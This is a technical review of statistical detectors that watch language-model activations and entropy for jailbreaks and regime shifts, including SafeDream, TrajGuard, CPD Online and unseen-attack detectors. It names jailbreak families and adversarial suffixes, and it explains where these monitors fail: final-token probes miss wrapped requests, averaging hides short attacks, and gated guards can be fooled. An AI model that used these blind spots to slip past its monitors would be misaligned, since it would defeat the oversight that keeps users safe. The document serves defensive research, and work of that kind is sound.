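In a basic hidden Markov model, each regime has a fixed distribution. A switching linear dynamical system also gives each regime a rule for how the activation moves:

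z_{t+1} = A_s z_t + b_s + noise

Here z_t is the activation, usually in a compressed form, and s is the current regime, which determines the matrix A_s and the vector b_s. Suppose z is a single number and A is 0.9 in both regimes, while b is 0 in the first and 0.5 in the second. Ignoring noise, z settles at 0 in the first regime and at 5 in the second. After a switch from the first to the second, z moves from 0 to 0.5, then 0.95, then 1.36, and takes seven steps to get halfway to 5. A sudden switch in the rule therefore moves the activation gradually. A model of this kind could place a change point at the start of a slope that looks like steady drift.

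Fitting a model with hidden regimes to raw activations is impractical. Each Llama-3.3-70B activation has 8,192 numbers, so the matrix for a single regime would contain 67 million. Researchers therefore compress the activations first. A simpler approach leaves out the movement rules. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) groups reasoning steps into clusters and counts how often each cluster follows another. Some clusters appeared mostly at the start of the reasoning, where the model set up the problem, and others mostly at the end.

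### What two studies of reasoning found

In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) collected about 9,800 reasoning chains from eight models and recorded the final-layer activation at the end of each sentence. They kept the 40 directions in which the activations varied most (the top principal components), which accounted for about half of the variation. They then fitted a single linear rule to predict each sentence's activation from the previous one. Its errors fell into several clusters, which they took as evidence of separate regimes. They chose four regimes using BIC and a similar criterion.

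The four-regime model predicted 68% of the variation in the next activation on reasoning held out from the fitting, compared with 51% for the single linear rule. In a fairer comparison, where both models used the same 40 components, four regimes predicted 74% and one regime predicted 58%. Four regimes applied to the uncompressed activations predicted only 60%, so compression improved accuracy as well as reducing computation.

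There are reasons to be cautious about these gains. The 9,800 chains contained about 40,000 steps between sentences, or roughly four per chain, which is very few for showing that a regime lasts. Carson and Reisizadeh also discarded small movements between sentences, which would make gradual change harder to find. Hindsight may also have improved the predictions, because they define the regime probabilities used for prediction from past sentences only, but say that they computed them with the algorithm that uses the whole sequence.

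Their model of adversarial persuasion is more relevant to safety monitoring. They gave Llama-2-70B and Gemma-7B prompts on 12 misinformation themes and inserted misleading prompts at chosen points in chains of about 50 sentences. At each sentence, they asked the language model whether the false claim was true. The answers tended to stay near rejection or move sharply to acceptance, and they fitted three regimes: factual, transitional and misinformed. The misleading prompts greatly increased the chance of entering the misinformed regime. The fitted model was 88% accurate for Llama and 85% accurate for Gemma at predicting whether the language model would end up accepting the claim.

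The size of the three-regime model's advantage over simpler methods is unclear because the paper gives conflicting figures for a single linear rule. The text says the rule predicts about 45% of the variation in the next activation, but the results table gives 35% for Llama and 33% for Gemma. The three-regime model predicts about 70% in both places. The sharp change in the answers is also weak evidence of a sudden internal switch, since a steady rise in log-odds produces an abrupt rise in probability. The study did not measure false alarms or detection delay.

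Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) ran many more checks in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*. They compared four ordinary models with versions trained for reasoning, again recording one activation per sentence, but from a single selected layer. They compressed the activations with CEBRA, a neural network that learns to place neighbouring sentences close together. The reasoning models used the equivalent of about five or six regimes on average, and the ordinary models between 2.6 and 5.3.

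The predictive gains were modest. Across the 12 cases in one set of tests, switching regimes increased the share of variation predicted by between 4 and 12 percentage points over a single linear rule. The controls addressed several ways in which the regimes might have been artefacts:

- **Order of sentences.** After the researchers shuffled the sentences, the switching model predicted worse than the single linear rule in all 12 cases.
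- **Training of the encoder.** CEBRA's preference for neighbouring sentences could create persistence by itself. When the researchers trained it on random pairs from the same chain instead, the reasoning models still had more persistent regimes than the ordinary ones.
- **Correct answers.** On problems that both versions of Qwen-14B solved, regimes lasted an average of 8.7 sentences in the reasoning model and 2.9 in the ordinary one.
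- **Built-in persistence.** Removing a setting meant to encourage long regimes made almost no difference.

Another test exchanged the regimes' movement rules at random, which made predictions much worse. This result is less convincing than the shuffling test, because the fitting procedure had matched each sentence to a rule partly by using the next activation. The procedure also used the next activation on shuffled sentences, and it still failed to beat a single linear rule.

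The compression method mattered a great deal. When Harrasse and colleagues used principal components, as Carson and Reisizadeh had, the chains broke into many short regimes. The fitted dynamics also seem specific to each language model, so an engineer would probably have to fit a new regime model for each one. In the earlier study, a system fitted to Llama-2-70B on mathematics problems predicted 73% of the variation on the same task and 65% on a different task, but only 48% when applied to Mistral-7B on mathematics.

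### Jailbreaks that a final-token probe misses

The reasoning studies looked for regimes, whereas *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) used hidden Markov models to find out why a common type of safety probe fails. The probe reads only the activation at the last token of a prompt, just before the model replies. Doda used a published probe for Llama-3.1-8B and trained similar ones for Mistral-7B and OLMo3-7B, all on plain harmful and harmless prompts.

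The tests used harmful requests that were not in the training data, 900 prompts that wrapped such requests in jailbreak templates (using techniques such as role-play and obfuscation), and XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The table shows the share of prompts each method flagged.

| Method and prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final-token probe, plain harmful | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
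| Final-token probe, wrapped harmful | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Final-token probe, harmless XSTest | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |
| Highest score over all tokens, wrapped harmful | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Highest score over all tokens, harmless XSTest | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-state trajectory models, wrapped harmful | 98.1% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Two-state trajectory models, harmless XSTest | 9.5% | 15.0% | 6.0% |

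A lower threshold would catch more wrapped requests, but the probe already flagged between a quarter and a third of the XSTest prompts. Making the probe's internal layer 16 times wider raised detection from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama but lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3.

Doda ran the probe at every token to find out whether it could have detected the harm earlier in the prompt. In 279 of the missed prompts, the original request was still recognisable inside the wrapper. In all 279, the probe's score rose above the threshold somewhere in the request and fell below it by the end. On Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, and the final score averaged 0.174.

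On Llama, the highest score in a harmless XSTest prompt also averaged 0.998, so a high score that later falls does not show that the probe detected harm and then stopped detecting it. The probe was trained only on final tokens, and its scores at other positions may mean very little. An alarm based on the highest score therefore flagged every prompt in both sets.

The trajectory method doesn't use the probe's scores. It reduces the activation at each token of the user's message to 64 principal components, and uses two hidden Markov models, each with two states. Doda fitted one to plain harmful prompts and the other to plain harmless ones. The score for a new prompt of T tokens is:

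s = (1/T)[log p_harm(z₁, …, z_T) − log p_benign(z₁, …, z_T)]

The forward filter computes each likelihood. It assigns a probability to each observation based on the earlier ones, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the whole prompt. In the four-token example, the tokens are about twice as likely under a model with both regimes as under a model with only the first. Doda's score compares the harmful and harmless models in this way and averages the result over the tokens. The threshold came from the plain training prompts, with no tuning on jailbreaks or XSTest.

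The method caught 236 of the 250 wrapped requests that the probe had missed on Llama, 106 of 118 on Mistral and 310 of 328 on OLMo3. It also raised fewer false alarms on XSTest than the probe. These results are impressive for a method that had seen no jailbreaks, but they may not be due to switching between states. The 64 principal components contained 12% to 34% of the squared length of the direction separating missed jailbreaks from harmless prompts, while the probe's 64 dimensions contained only 2% to 4%. Better dimensions and more tokens might account for most of the improvement. A comparison with one-state models would have been a simple test of this, but Doda doesn't report one.

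The method might also be detecting the jailbreak templates themselves. They are unusual text, and the harmful model could fit them better than the harmless one whatever request they contain. Putting harmless requests in the same templates would show whether this happens, but the study didn't do this. Longer prompts also tended to get somewhat higher scores within most of the test sets. The correlations between length and score, from −0.03 to 0.48, are too weak for the score to be simply a measure of length, but the difference in length between jailbreaks and XSTest prompts could still have affected the scores.

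This procedure does not identify regime shifts. It scores a complete prompt by comparing two fitted models, and the score can be high even if the most probable state never changes. Averaging over the prompt could also hide a short attack in a long text, as it did with some of the Gemini probes. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic for probe failures and explicitly does not offer it as a detector for deployment.

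### When is a fitted state a computational regime?

A hidden Markov model will find states even where there are none. If a score rises steadily from 0 to 2 over 1,000 tokens, a two-state model will usually split the stream near the middle, with averages of about 0.5 and 1.5. The states will appear very persistent, and BIC will probably prefer them to a single state. Shuffling the tokens would destroy the pattern, so the model would pass a shuffle test too. The controls used by Harrasse and colleagues show that the order of the sentences matters, but they can't rule out a smooth process that the model has divided into states. Several linear rules can also approximate one curved rule, which would improve predictions without any real switching. A good test would compare the regime model with a flexible model that changes smoothly, with both using only past observations.

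The number of regimes is uncertain for a related reason. Harrasse and colleagues prove that a model can split one true regime into duplicates without changing the likelihood of the data. Switches between the duplicates would look like regime shifts, and nothing in the fit would show that they were meaningless. A penalty for extra parameters makes this less likely but can't rule it out. Regimes are unlikely to be a reliable basis for alarms if they and their boundaries change when an engineer refits the model with a different number of states or another method of compression.

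Even a real and repeatable state may describe the text more than the model's computation. Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, built a test case with a known answer. Jerpelea had a language model write 400,000 short documents and steered it at each token in one of eight directions arranged in a ring. At each token, the direction had a 5% chance of changing to one of its two neighbours. Jerpelea then trained a small model from scratch on the documents and tried to read the steering direction from that model's activations.

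A linear readout identified the state 58% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing. Even an ideal filter that knew the transition rates and the first model's token probabilities got only 76%. The activations therefore contained a rough version of what a forward filter would compute. When Jerpelea trained another model on text where the state jumped at random instead of moving around the ring, the readout still got 52%, so most of the accuracy didn't depend on learning the correct transitions.

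When Jerpelea averaged the activations for each state and plotted them, the eight averages formed a ring in the correct order, but this pattern was misleading. Activations retain traces of earlier text, so each average included some of the neighbouring states. The ring disappeared from the plot when only tokens from before the first switch were used, though a more sensitive analysis did find a weaker ring in the correct order. Engineers looking for regimes in conversations face the same problem, because activations just after a switch partly reflect the text before it.

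If activations track hidden properties of text, a state that appears during role-play may only mean that the model has recognised the text as role-play. Changing the state directly and observing what the model does would give stronger evidence. Harrasse and colleagues tried something similar by nudging ordinary models' activations every 20 tokens towards the regimes of their reasoning counterparts. They used problems the ordinary models had failed in all eight attempts, and with the nudges the models solved 22% to 60% of them within eight attempts, depending on the model and dataset.

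This suggests that the fitted dynamics can affect behaviour, but the comparison rate was zero because of how the researchers selected the problems. The model would probably solve some of them in eight new attempts without nudges. Random nudges of the same size would also be a useful comparison, since any disturbance might lead a model to try different solutions. The experiment also used a simpler method than a hidden Markov filter. Because hindsight was unavailable while the model was writing, the researchers assigned each activation to the regime with the nearest average.

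A state may be useful for safety monitoring even if it only reflects the kind of text the model is reading, as long as the monitor's error rate is reliably different when that state is active. Checking this requires labelled harmful and harmless examples from each state, which may be hard to find for a rare state that appears mainly during attacks.

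## How well has sequential detection worked on jailbreaks?

In tests published in 2026, sequential detectors caught most of the jailbreaks that researchers tried, often before the model had written much harmful text. But these results were partly due to other components of the systems, and the harmless text in the tests was often easy to tell apart from the attacks. The tests also measured only whether a detector could find attacks, which is a narrower task than detecting regime shifts. None measured whether a detector could tell when a safety monitor had stopped working.

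### SafeDream: one score per turn

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tries to detect multi-turn jailbreaks before the model complies. Each time the user sends a message, the system runs the conversation so far through Qwen2.5-7B and reduces the 3,584 numbers in the layer 19 activation to 69: the positions along five directions associated with refusal, and 64 features that a small network learns to extract. A second small network, trained to predict what share of three safety classifiers would call the model's reply harmful, turns the 69 numbers into a risk score between 0 and 1.

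The system then adds up the scores with a version of CUSUM:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + log(r_t/(1 − r_t)) − κ)

Here r_t is the risk score at turn t, and κ is the average log-odds in harmless conversations. Suppose κ is −3, which corresponds to a risk score of about 5%. A turn that scores 12% has log-odds of about −2, so it adds about 1 to the sum. Four such turns add about 4, although none would look alarming on its own.

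SafeDream raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold. If the sum is just below the threshold, the system simulates the next three turns, using a small transformer to predict how the 69 numbers would change after further messages from the user. It does this eight times with messages drawn at random from attack conversations and eight times with messages from harmless ones. If the sum ends up much higher on average in the attack simulations, the system raises the alarm early, because further attack messages should have a strong effect on a conversation that is close to a jailbreak.

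To measure how early the alarms came, Yan and colleagues defined the compliance point as the first turn at which at least two of the three classifiers called the reply harmful. The lead is the number of turns between the alarm and that point. They tested the system on three sets of multi-turn attacks:

| Attack set | Average lead, in turns | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
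| XGuard-Train | 1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| SafeDialBench | 1.20 | 91.8% | 6.6% |
| SafeMTData | 1.06 | 89.7% | 8.0% |

The best of eight alternatives, a version of the model retrained to refuse attacks, had leads of 0.31 to 0.55 turns. Five of the eight were separate safety classifiers, and all five had negative leads, partly because of how the researchers used them. WildGuard, for example, judged the model's replies, so it couldn't correctly flag a harmful reply before the model had written it. SafeDream reads the user's message before the model answers, so even a lead of zero would be early enough to block the first harmful reply, provided the software holds the reply back.

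The lead depends heavily on what counts as compliance. If a flag from any one of the three classifiers is enough, the average lead on XGuard-Train falls from 1.11 to −1.53, so the alarm typically comes after the first questionable reply. If all three must agree, the lead rises to 1.54. SafeDream did better than the strongest alternatives under each definition, but an operator who worries about partial compliance would not regard it as an early-warning system. An attack that the detector misses also has no lead, and SafeDream missed about one in nine on XGuard-Train.

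### How much did CUSUM contribute to SafeDream?

Yan and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time and repeated the XGuard-Train test:

| Version | Average lead, in turns | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.11 | 88.7% | 7.9% |
| Without CUSUM | 1.49 | 93.8% | 13.8% |
| Without simulations | 0.53 | 75.4% | 10.2% |
| Attack simulations only | 1.01 | 86.2% | 25.6% |

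Without CUSUM, the system caught more attacks, and earlier, but it flagged nearly twice as many harmless conversations. This is the usual trade-off between false alarms and delay, so it doesn't show that CUSUM is better than raising the threshold on the individual scores. A fair comparison would set both versions to the same false-alarm rate and compare how early each detects attacks.

The false-alarm rate rose from 7.9% to 10.2% without simulations, even though simulations can only add alarms under the alarm rule. Something else must have differed between the two versions, perhaps the thresholds or the training of the risk score, which also uses simulated turns. The simulations may still account for much of the lead, but the table doesn't show how much.

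The evidence also conflicts on whether the order of the turns matters. Shuffling the turns lowered the AUROC from 0.91 to 0.63, and a network that processed each turn independently scored 0.52, barely better than chance. Yet when the researchers removed the transformer that links the turns, which they describe as reducing the system to single-turn classification, the system still caught 83% of attacks while flagging 9.8% of harmless conversations. A detector with an AUROC of 0.52 couldn't do that, so the two single-turn versions must have differed in some important way.

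The choice of harmless conversations is a more serious problem. For each attack, GPT-4o wrote a harmless conversation on the same topic and of similar length, and the researchers replaced any that a classifier flagged. Matching the topics stopped the detector from relying on subject matter, but other systems had generated the attacks, so the detector could have learned to recognise GPT-4o's style. Replacing the flagged conversations also removed harmless ones that looked suspicious, which are the most likely to cause false alarms. SafeDream's 7.9% false-alarm rate could rise sharply on real conversations, as the gradient detector's did.

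The XGuard-Train conversations averaged only about five turns, which leaves CUSUM little evidence to accumulate. Short conversations may be a problem for CUSUM in general. When Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, applied it to scores computed from the text of four-turn attacks, it raised an alarm in only 12% of the conversations where the jailbreak succeeded. All of Yan and colleagues' experiments used one model, and they note that other models would need their own refusal directions and training, and that unfamiliar kinds of attack might also require retraining.

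### TrajGuard: following the reply

A model's activations can resemble those for harmless text while it reads a jailbreak prompt, but not while it writes the reply. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrajGuard*, therefore monitored activations during the reply. They first ran 8,000 harmless and 10,000 malicious instructions through each model, recorded activations at eight layers, and compressed them to 64 principal components. For each layer, they calculated the centre and spread of the harmless and malicious groups.

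During a reply, the system measures how far each new activation is from both groups. It uses the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Here z is the compressed activation, μ is the centre of a group, and Σ is the group's covariance matrix, which describes how widely the group varies in each direction. The formula measures distance relative to that variation. If z is a single number, the formula gives its distance from the centre in standard deviations. For example, if the centre is 5, a value of 7 is 2 standard deviations away when the standard deviation is 1, but only half a standard deviation away when it is 4.

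The risk at each layer is the distance from the harmless group minus the distance from the malicious one. TrajGuard averages it over eight tokens after discarding extreme values, then averages over the eight layers. Finally, it mixes the result r̄_t with the previous score:

p_t = 0.2 r̄_t + 0.8 p_{t−1}

If r̄_t jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there, p_t goes from 0 to 2, then 3.6, 4.9 and 5.9. This smoothing means one odd token has little effect, but it also delays detection by a few tokens. When the score exceeds a threshold for three consecutive tokens, TrajGuard pauses the reply and prompts a language model to classify the text so far as safe or unsafe. By default, this is the same model that is generating the reply. If the output is "unsafe", TrajGuard ends the reply. Otherwise, it resets the score to zero and lets the reply continue.

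Liu and colleagues tested 12 attacks on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests. They afterwards used GPT-4o to classify whether each attack had succeeded.

| Model | Successful attacks, no defence | Successful attacks with TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 10% |
| Vicuna-7B | 75% | 5% |

This gives the 95% average defence rate that the paper reports. About 35% of the attacks would have failed with no defence. TrajGuard stopped about 92% of the rest, which is a more informative figure. Results were similar on a larger model, Qwen3-32B, where 5% of attacks succeeded.

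On average, the alarm came 18 to 33 tokens into the reply for most attacks, but about 86 tokens in for DeepInception, by which point the model has written a paragraph. If the software shows each token immediately, the user could already have seen some harmful text.

The average scores also show that Vicuna-7B's activations moved towards the malicious group almost immediately, while Llama-2-7B's did not do so for more than 37 tokens. Averaging could hide abrupt shifts within single replies, as it could for many-shot prompts, but most studies of context effects lack token-by-token measurements like these.

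### The statistic and the judge

On Vicuna-7B, TrajGuard flagged none of 200 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. On 250 XSTest prompts, which are harmless but sound dangerous, the false-positive rate was 37% without TrajGuard and 1.5 percentage points higher with it, a difference of about four prompts.

The judge deserves most of the credit for TrajGuard's low rate:

| Version, on Vicuna-7B | Added false positives | Added time per reply |
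|---|---|---|
| Activation statistic alone | 18.4 points | 0.8 ms |
| Judge alone, every 40 tokens | 1.0 point | 750 ms |
| Both | 1.0 point | 190 ms |

The judge alone did as well on false positives as the full system. The statistic helped by reducing how often the judge was called, which cut the added time by three-quarters. Without a judge, the statistic would raise false alarms on nearly one in five of these harmless prompts. The comparison doesn't include attack success rates, so it doesn't show how many attacks the judge alone would have stopped.

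The judge also caused some of the misses. Liu and colleagues replaced it with Qwen3Guard, a dedicated safety model, after training it on other examples of the two attacks that TrajGuard handled worst. DeepInception's success rate on Vicuna-7B fell from 16% to zero, and Cipher's fell from 13% to 7%. The activation statistic had not changed, so it must have already been flagging those DeepInception replies, which the original judge then let through.

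Requiring three consecutive high scores is less strict than it sounds, because each score shares most of its data with the one before. Liu and colleagues set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of scores on harmless text. If successive scores were independent, harmless replies would exceed it three times in a row about once in every 8 million tokens. The statistic actually triggered the judge about once in every 17 Alpaca replies, which is once in about 2,100 tokens even if every reply ran to 128 tokens, the limit used in the tests.

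The rule still had a large effect with the judge in place. Stopping after one high score let 2% of attacks succeed and added 8.9 percentage points to the false positive rate. Waiting for three high scores let 5% succeed and added 1.5 points, and waiting for five let 10% succeed and added 0.8 points. The judge evidently makes mistakes too, and it has more chances to stop a harmless reply when the statistic triggers it more often.

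Qwen3Guard also did well as a simple prompt filter, with average attack success rates of 7% to 9%. On Mistral-7B it was slightly better than TrajGuard. But it raised the false positive rate on XSTest by 12.4 percentage points and added more than 40 milliseconds per token, compared with about 5 for TrajGuard. The harmless tests used 450 short prompts and no long role-plays or multi-turn conversations, where activations might move away from the harmless group even when the content is harmless. Liu and colleagues expect that specialised subjects such as medicine and law may require new reference data.

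### CPD Online: a change in uncertainty

Some automated attacks add a passage of optimised text, called an adversarial suffix, to the end of a harmful request. This creates a real change point at a known token. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* presents a detector for such suffixes called CPD Online. It monitors the model's uncertainty about the next token, which the researchers measure as entropy:

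H_t = −Σᵥ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability that the model gives to token v. The entropy is 0.69 nats if only two tokens are possible and they are equally likely, and 2.3 nats if there are ten. CPD Online computes entropy from the model's output, not its activations, so it can run on any system that provides the full set of token probabilities. For the same reason, its results are only indirect evidence of how well a detector on activations would work.

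The detector uses the entropy values in the system prompt as its baseline. It subtracts the baseline median from each entropy value in the user's message, divides by a measure of the baseline's spread, and adds up the results with CUSUM. It needs no training, and it computes entropy from probabilities the model has already calculated.

For each of six models, the researchers used 1,012 attacks from five families: GCG, AutoDAN, AdvPrompter, BEAST and AutoDAN-HGA. They compared these with 1,012 harmless prompts chosen to have similar perplexity, a measure of how surprising the text is to the model. Perplexity filters are a common defence against adversarial suffixes, but because of this matching, a simple perplexity filter did about as well as chance, with AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.51.

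On LLaMA-2-7B, CPD Online had an AUROC of 0.88 and an F1 score of 0.82. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The best alternative, which looked for high perplexity within short stretches of text, had an F1 of 0.74. Across the six models, CPD Online had F1 scores from 0.77 to 0.85, beating the best alternative on five and practically tying with it on Vicuna-7B.

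This study also provides the cleanest evidence that accumulation helps, because the researchers tried both CUSUM and a single-token threshold on the same signals, entropy and token loss (how unexpected each actual token was).

| Method, on LLaMA-2-7B | F1 with entropy | F1 with token loss |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold on the highest single token | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| CUSUM | 0.82 | 0.87 |

CUSUM raised F1 by 12 to 14 points for both token loss and entropy. Token loss did better, but the researchers kept entropy because the system prompt gave them a natural baseline for it.

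### Where the alarms fell

On LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6% of CPD Online's triggers fell inside the adversarial suffix, and the other 20.5% were on harmless prompts with no suffix. On prompts with a suffix, every trigger came after the suffix had started, which makes the triggers useful for locating the attack. For the perplexity windows, only 17% to 46% of triggers fell entirely inside the suffix.

The false-alarm rate is much less impressive. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on data where half the prompts were attacks. F1 was 0.82 and 20.5% of triggers were false, which implies that the detector caught about 85% of attacks and flagged about 22% of harmless prompts. In a separate experiment with different harmless prompts, it flagged 29% of them and caught 84% of attacks. Real traffic contains far fewer attacks, so an operator would need a higher threshold and would miss more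 attacks.

CPD Online's advantage over perplexity windows also disappeared when the researchers tested on a family of attacks they had left out while choosing the threshold. Average F1 scores were 0.45 to 0.49 for CPD Online and 0.47 to 0.51 for the windows. Much of the drop from 0.82 probably comes from the mix of prompts, because a held-out family has only 100 to 312 attacks, compared with 1,012 harmless prompts. With 200 attacks, a detector that still caught 85% of them and flagged 22% of harmless prompts would have an F1 of about 0.57.

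Like SafeDream, CPD Online subtracts only the typical harmless value from each observation, so harmless text produces little of the downward drift that normally keeps the sum near zero. For independent, normally distributed observations and a threshold of five standard deviations, a false alarm occurs after about 38 observations on average with no drift, and after about 940 if the detector subtracts an extra half standard deviation from each observation. A long harmless prompt is therefore more likely to cause a false alarm than a short one. When the researchers subtracted the extra half-deviation at each token, however, F1 fell from 0.82 to 0.77 on LLaMA-2-7B and from 0.80 to 0.70 on Vicuna-13B.

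### A cheap first stage for a guard model

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if it is used only to choose which prompts to check more closely. The researchers used CPD Online this way with LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier from Meta that took about half a second per prompt. LLaMA Guard checked only the prompts with a high enough CUSUM score, and the system accepted the rest unchecked.

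The test used 17,297 prompts, of which 724 were attacks. At the threshold with the best F1, the gate avoided 22% of the calls to the first version of LLaMA Guard and 17% of the calls to the second. The researchers also searched for the threshold that avoided the most calls without lowering the F1 score, rounded to two decimal places, which raised these figures to 42% and 34%. The higher figures may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds using the same prompts.

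| First version of LLaMA Guard | Without gate | With gate, highest savings |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 85% | 82% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 77% | 81% |
| Calls avoided | 0 | 7,301 |

The gate saved 7,301 calls, or a little over an hour of computing time, but missed about 20 more attacks. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm each attack could do. The study tested only optimised suffixes, and the gate may provide little protection against jailbreaks written in ordinary language. If a role-play prompt doesn't raise the model's uncertainty, the system will accept it without running the guard.

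### Entropy in the middle layers

Entropy can also be computed from a model's intermediate layers. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer. This gives a provisional prediction of the next token, which has its own entropy. They did this at eight layers for every token in a prompt and measured whether the entropy tended to rise or fall.

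One measure was the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which was down for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and up for Gemma-7b. For example, a Llama prompt with entropies of 5, 4, 4.5 and 3 scores 0.67 because entropy falls in two of the three steps. The researchers compared prompts from three datasets of harmful requests with prompts from two harmless datasets, and repeated the test with harmless prompts that resemble harmful requests. The table shows average AUROCs at a layer about 69% of the way through each model.

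| Model | Ordinary harmless prompts | Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-7b | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The results in the second column are worse than chance. On Llama and Qwen, a harmless prompt from this set scored as more harmful than a harmful one about 65% of the time. The harmless prompts included a question about how to dispose of hazardous medical waste and a request for a fictional biography of an identity thief. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is put together rather than whether it is harmful. They present the work as a diagnosis rather than a finished detector.

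In their layer-by-layer results for Llama, the highest entropy in the prompt gave an AUROC of 0.93 at the first layer, where the model has done hardly any processing. The measure can reflect little more there than the prompt's word choice and length, so simple differences between the datasets might explain much of the success in the first column. The researchers list comparisons with length and topic as future work.

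The study is also less relevant to jailbreaks than its title suggests. The harmful prompts came from standard benchmarks, and nobody checked whether they made the models comply. Each score is computed from a complete prompt, and there is no threshold, change point or alarm time. A live detector would have to compute the trend from the tokens so far, and the first few tokens of any prompt could easily show a trend by chance.

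### What counted as a change

These studies use the language of change and drift for quite different events:

| Detector | What counts as the change | When it checks | Main measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDream | The first reply that most classifiers call harmful | Before each reply | Attacks caught, and turns of warning |
| TrajGuard | Activations that stay closer to malicious instructions than to harmless ones | At each generated token | Attacks that fail |
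| CPD Online | The start of an adversarial suffix | At each prompt token | Attacks caught, and alarms inside the suffix |
| Middle-layer entropy | No single point, only a trend | After the whole prompt | Harmful prompts ranked above harmless ones |

Only CPD Online has an exact change point that the researchers created. SafeDream's compliance point marks a change in behaviour, but the activations may have shifted several turns earlier. An alarm one turn before compliance could therefore come early enough to block a harmful reply and still be late in detecting the internal regime change.

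In each case, the researchers scored the detector on how well it separated attacks from harmless text. A test of regime-shift detection would need a safety monitor running at the same time, with a record of when its error rate rose above the calibrated level. Under the researchers' scoring, a detector gets credit for flagging an attack that the monitor already flags correctly, although the second alarm adds nothing. An alarm on a harmless role-play counts as a false positive, even if the role-play makes the monitor's scores unreliable and a warning would be useful.

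TrajGuard stops a reply only if its judge also flags it, and the gated version of CPD Online blocks a prompt only if LLaMA Guard also flags it. This is a sensible way to reduce false alarms when the second model is reliable. But some of the suffixes in the CPD Online study had been optimised to fool LLaMA Guard. When such a suffix works, the gated system accepts the prompt even if CPD Online correctly detects a change, because it can't block a prompt that LLaMA Guard has passed.

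### Attacks from outside the calibration set

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of failing monitors. It examines whether a detector can detect that attackers have switched to an attack method absent from its calibration data. The detector tracks a stream of attack prompts, one prompt at a time, rather than the tokens of one conversation.

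The Persist-3 detector measures how far a new prompt's activation is from the centre of each known attack method's prompts. It converts each distance to a p-value, the share of calibration prompts that were at least as far away. For each method, it averages −log p over the last ten prompts, then takes the lowest of these averages. A high result means that the recent prompts don't fit any known method, and three high results in a row raise an alarm. The detector is designed not to raise an alarm when the attacks switch from one known method to another, although it can do so briefly while the last ten prompts contain a mixture of methods.

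The researchers used 11 attack methods and four models, and left out one method at a time. In streams where attackers switched to the omitted method after 500 prompts, Persist-3 detected the switch within the next 500 prompts 46% of the time. A version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream did so 65% of the time. Neither raised an alarm in any of 1,835 streams from a single known method. Detection rates were higher for methods whose activations were farther from those of all the known methods, with a correlation of 0.98.

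Qian and colleagues then added the detectors to two existing guardrails and replayed streams that included attacks the guardrails had missed. After an alarm, the system sent every later prompt for stricter review. As a result, the share of otherwise successful attacks that it stopped rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, from starting points of 40% and 30%. For every 100 additional prompts sent for review, it stopped five to eight such attacks.

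This result suggests that detecting an unfamiliar source can compensate for some of a guardrail's misses. But the result measures how many attacks were stopped, not whether the guardrail's error rate had changed by the time of the alarm. A new attack method could be far from the known ones in activation space and still be easy for the guardrail to catch, or close to them and hard to catch. The streams also contained only attack prompts, so the absence of false alarms doesn't show how the detector would respond when ordinary users change the subject.

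## What does a low false-alarm rate cost in delay and missed cases?

Raising a detector's threshold makes false alarms rarer, but it also delays true alarms, and a conversation may end before a late alarm occurs. Most jailbreak studies report results at a single threshold, so they show little of this trade-off. Researchers have measured it in more detail for four other failures: hallucinations, repetition loops, agents that follow instructions hidden in a tool's output, and agents that misreport what they have done. Two of the four studies didn't use activations from the model that failed, but all four still show that a detector with an excellent AUROC can become nearly useless when false alarms have to be rare.

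### False alarms per token and per conversation

Statisticians usually count false alarms per observation. The survey *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) defines the false-alarm rate as one divided by the average run length, so a run length of 10,000 tokens means a rate of 0.01%. People running a monitor probably care more about the share of harmless conversations that raise an alarm, which is much higher.

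Pollak and Tartakovsky (2007), in *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times*, give a way to convert one into the other. They proved that, when the threshold is high, CUSUM is about equally likely to raise its first false alarm at any token, however long it has already run. This gives:

chance of a false alarm in m tokens ≈ 1 − (1 − 1/run length)^m

If a detector's average run length before a false alarm is 10,000 tokens, the chance of a false alarm in a 2,000-token conversation is 1 − 0.9999^2,000, or about 18%. Reducing that chance to 1% requires an average run length of nearly 200,000. These figures assume that the chance of a false alarm is the same at every token. In simulations with 100,000 runs per threshold, this approximation was already very good at an average run length of about 120. If the observations are independent, CUSUM doesn't produce a cluster of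 very early false alarms that a long average could hide.

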